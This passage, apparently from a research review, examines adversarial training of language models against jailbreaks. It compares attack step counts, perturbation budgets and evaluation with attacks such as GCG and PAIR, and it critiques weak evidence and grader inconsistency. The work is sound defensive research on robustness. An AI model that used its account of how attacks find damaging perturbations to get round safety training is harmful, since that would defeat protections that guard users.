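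| Zhu and colleagues | Embeddings | 2–3 | 0.025–0.15 | 0.15–0.6 for the whole input | 2–3 passes per update |
| Li and colleagues (FreeLB) | Embeddings | 10 or 30 | Fixed | No norm limit | 10 or 30 passes per update |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embeddings | 10 | 0.0001–0.001 | 5–30% of average length, per token | About 12 passes per harmful example |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Embeddings and four layers | Not stated | Not stated | Tuned for each experiment | 9 times refusal training |
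| *SecPO* | Ten added embeddings | 5 or 10 | 0.0005 (AdamW) | Ten embeddings | 5 or 10 passes plus the update |

### Tests of the step count

Xhonneux and colleagues trained one model, Gemma-2B, with a single attack step. GCG's success rate against it fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The model lost slightly more general ability, dropping 2.5 points on a knowledge test instead of 1.4. By their count, each training example needs three gradient passes instead of 12, so training takes a quarter of the compute.

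One step may therefore be enough, but the evidence is thin. The evaluation used only 40 requests, and the apparent advantage of one step is that three attacks succeeded against the one-step model and seven against the multi-step model. Xhonneux and colleagues also raised the step size to the full budget for the one-step model, so the comparison changes both K and α. They tested that model only with GCG, so we don't know whether it resists rewritten prompts. It showed no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that Wong and colleagues described in image models, but one training run can't rule it out.

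*SecPO* comes closest to a controlled test of the step count. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with five or ten attack steps, placing the added embeddings at three positions in the input. Ten steps gave a lower attack success rate than five at all three positions. If the step count made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in eight.

*SecPO* kept the attack's learning rate at 0.0005 for both five and ten steps. Its optimizer, AdamW, typically moves each coordinate by about the learning rate at every step, so ten steps could move the embeddings about twice as far as five. Doubling the learning rate for the five-step attack would have shown whether the extra distance explains the gain from using ten steps.

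None of these experiments isolates the effect of K or α on a chat model. Ten steps is common but has not been shown to be optimal, and the diminishing returns seen on images may or may not hold for text.

### From changed embeddings to real prompts

A model can resist every small change to its embeddings and still fail on a prompt that someone types. Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, which is about 28 times a budget of 5% of the length. Replacing one word can therefore move the input far outside the training budget. An appended string adds tokens that were not available to the training attack, and a rewritten request may share few words with the original.

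Zhu and colleagues call an embedding attack strictly stronger than a text attack because it can make changes that no text can produce. That is true only if the perturbation budget also includes the changes that text can produce. Extra steps don't enlarge the budget, so they can strengthen the attack only by finding damaging changes within it that a shorter attack missed.

It is therefore surprising that continuous training helps against prompts at all. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a much simpler model, a transformer without the usual nonlinear attention, which learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They proved that its error under an attack on the last M of N examples is at most of the order of

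$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

Here ρ limits the attack on the raw examples, ε is the training budget in embedding space, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on changed embeddings can protect against changed inputs. With the matrix held fixed, setting ε to half the smallest singular value lowers the first term by only 6%, while setting ε equal to that singular value halves the term.

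The proof concerns an exact solution to a simplified training problem, so K doesn't appear in it. It supports choosing a large enough budget but gives no reason to add steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four models. All the models were versions of Gemma-2B, so the result may not extend to other models or to attacks such as PAIR.

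Adding real text to the training attack is a more direct remedy. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous and discrete attacks, and reports that training on only one kind limits how well robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reports that MixAT's running time is comparable to that of purely continuous training.

Evaluation also needs both kinds of attack. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses text attacks to represent realistic threats and embedding attacks to test the worst case. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the norm limit from their embedding attack, it broke every model. The gradients still led the attack to a harmful answer, which is some evidence against gradient masking, but the result also shows that the models are protected only against perturbations of limited size.

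A low success rate under text attacks is harder to interpret. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that finding adversarial text is a hard discrete search, so it is unclear how to confirm that a model is robust. Some defences also look strong because they hide the information the search needs. Li and colleagues tested a defence that combines predictions on many altered copies of a text. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when it averaged the model's scores and 78.6% when it took a vote, because a vote rarely reveals when a word change makes the model slightly less certain.

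The measured success rate also depends on the grader. Before any extra training, PAIR succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 8.9% of requests according to one automatic grader and 54.0% according to another. A comparison of step counts should therefore use one grader throughout. It should also hold the budget and total travel fixed and include attacks that rewrite the request. It needs far more than 40 requests, because an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one requires about 430 requests per model.
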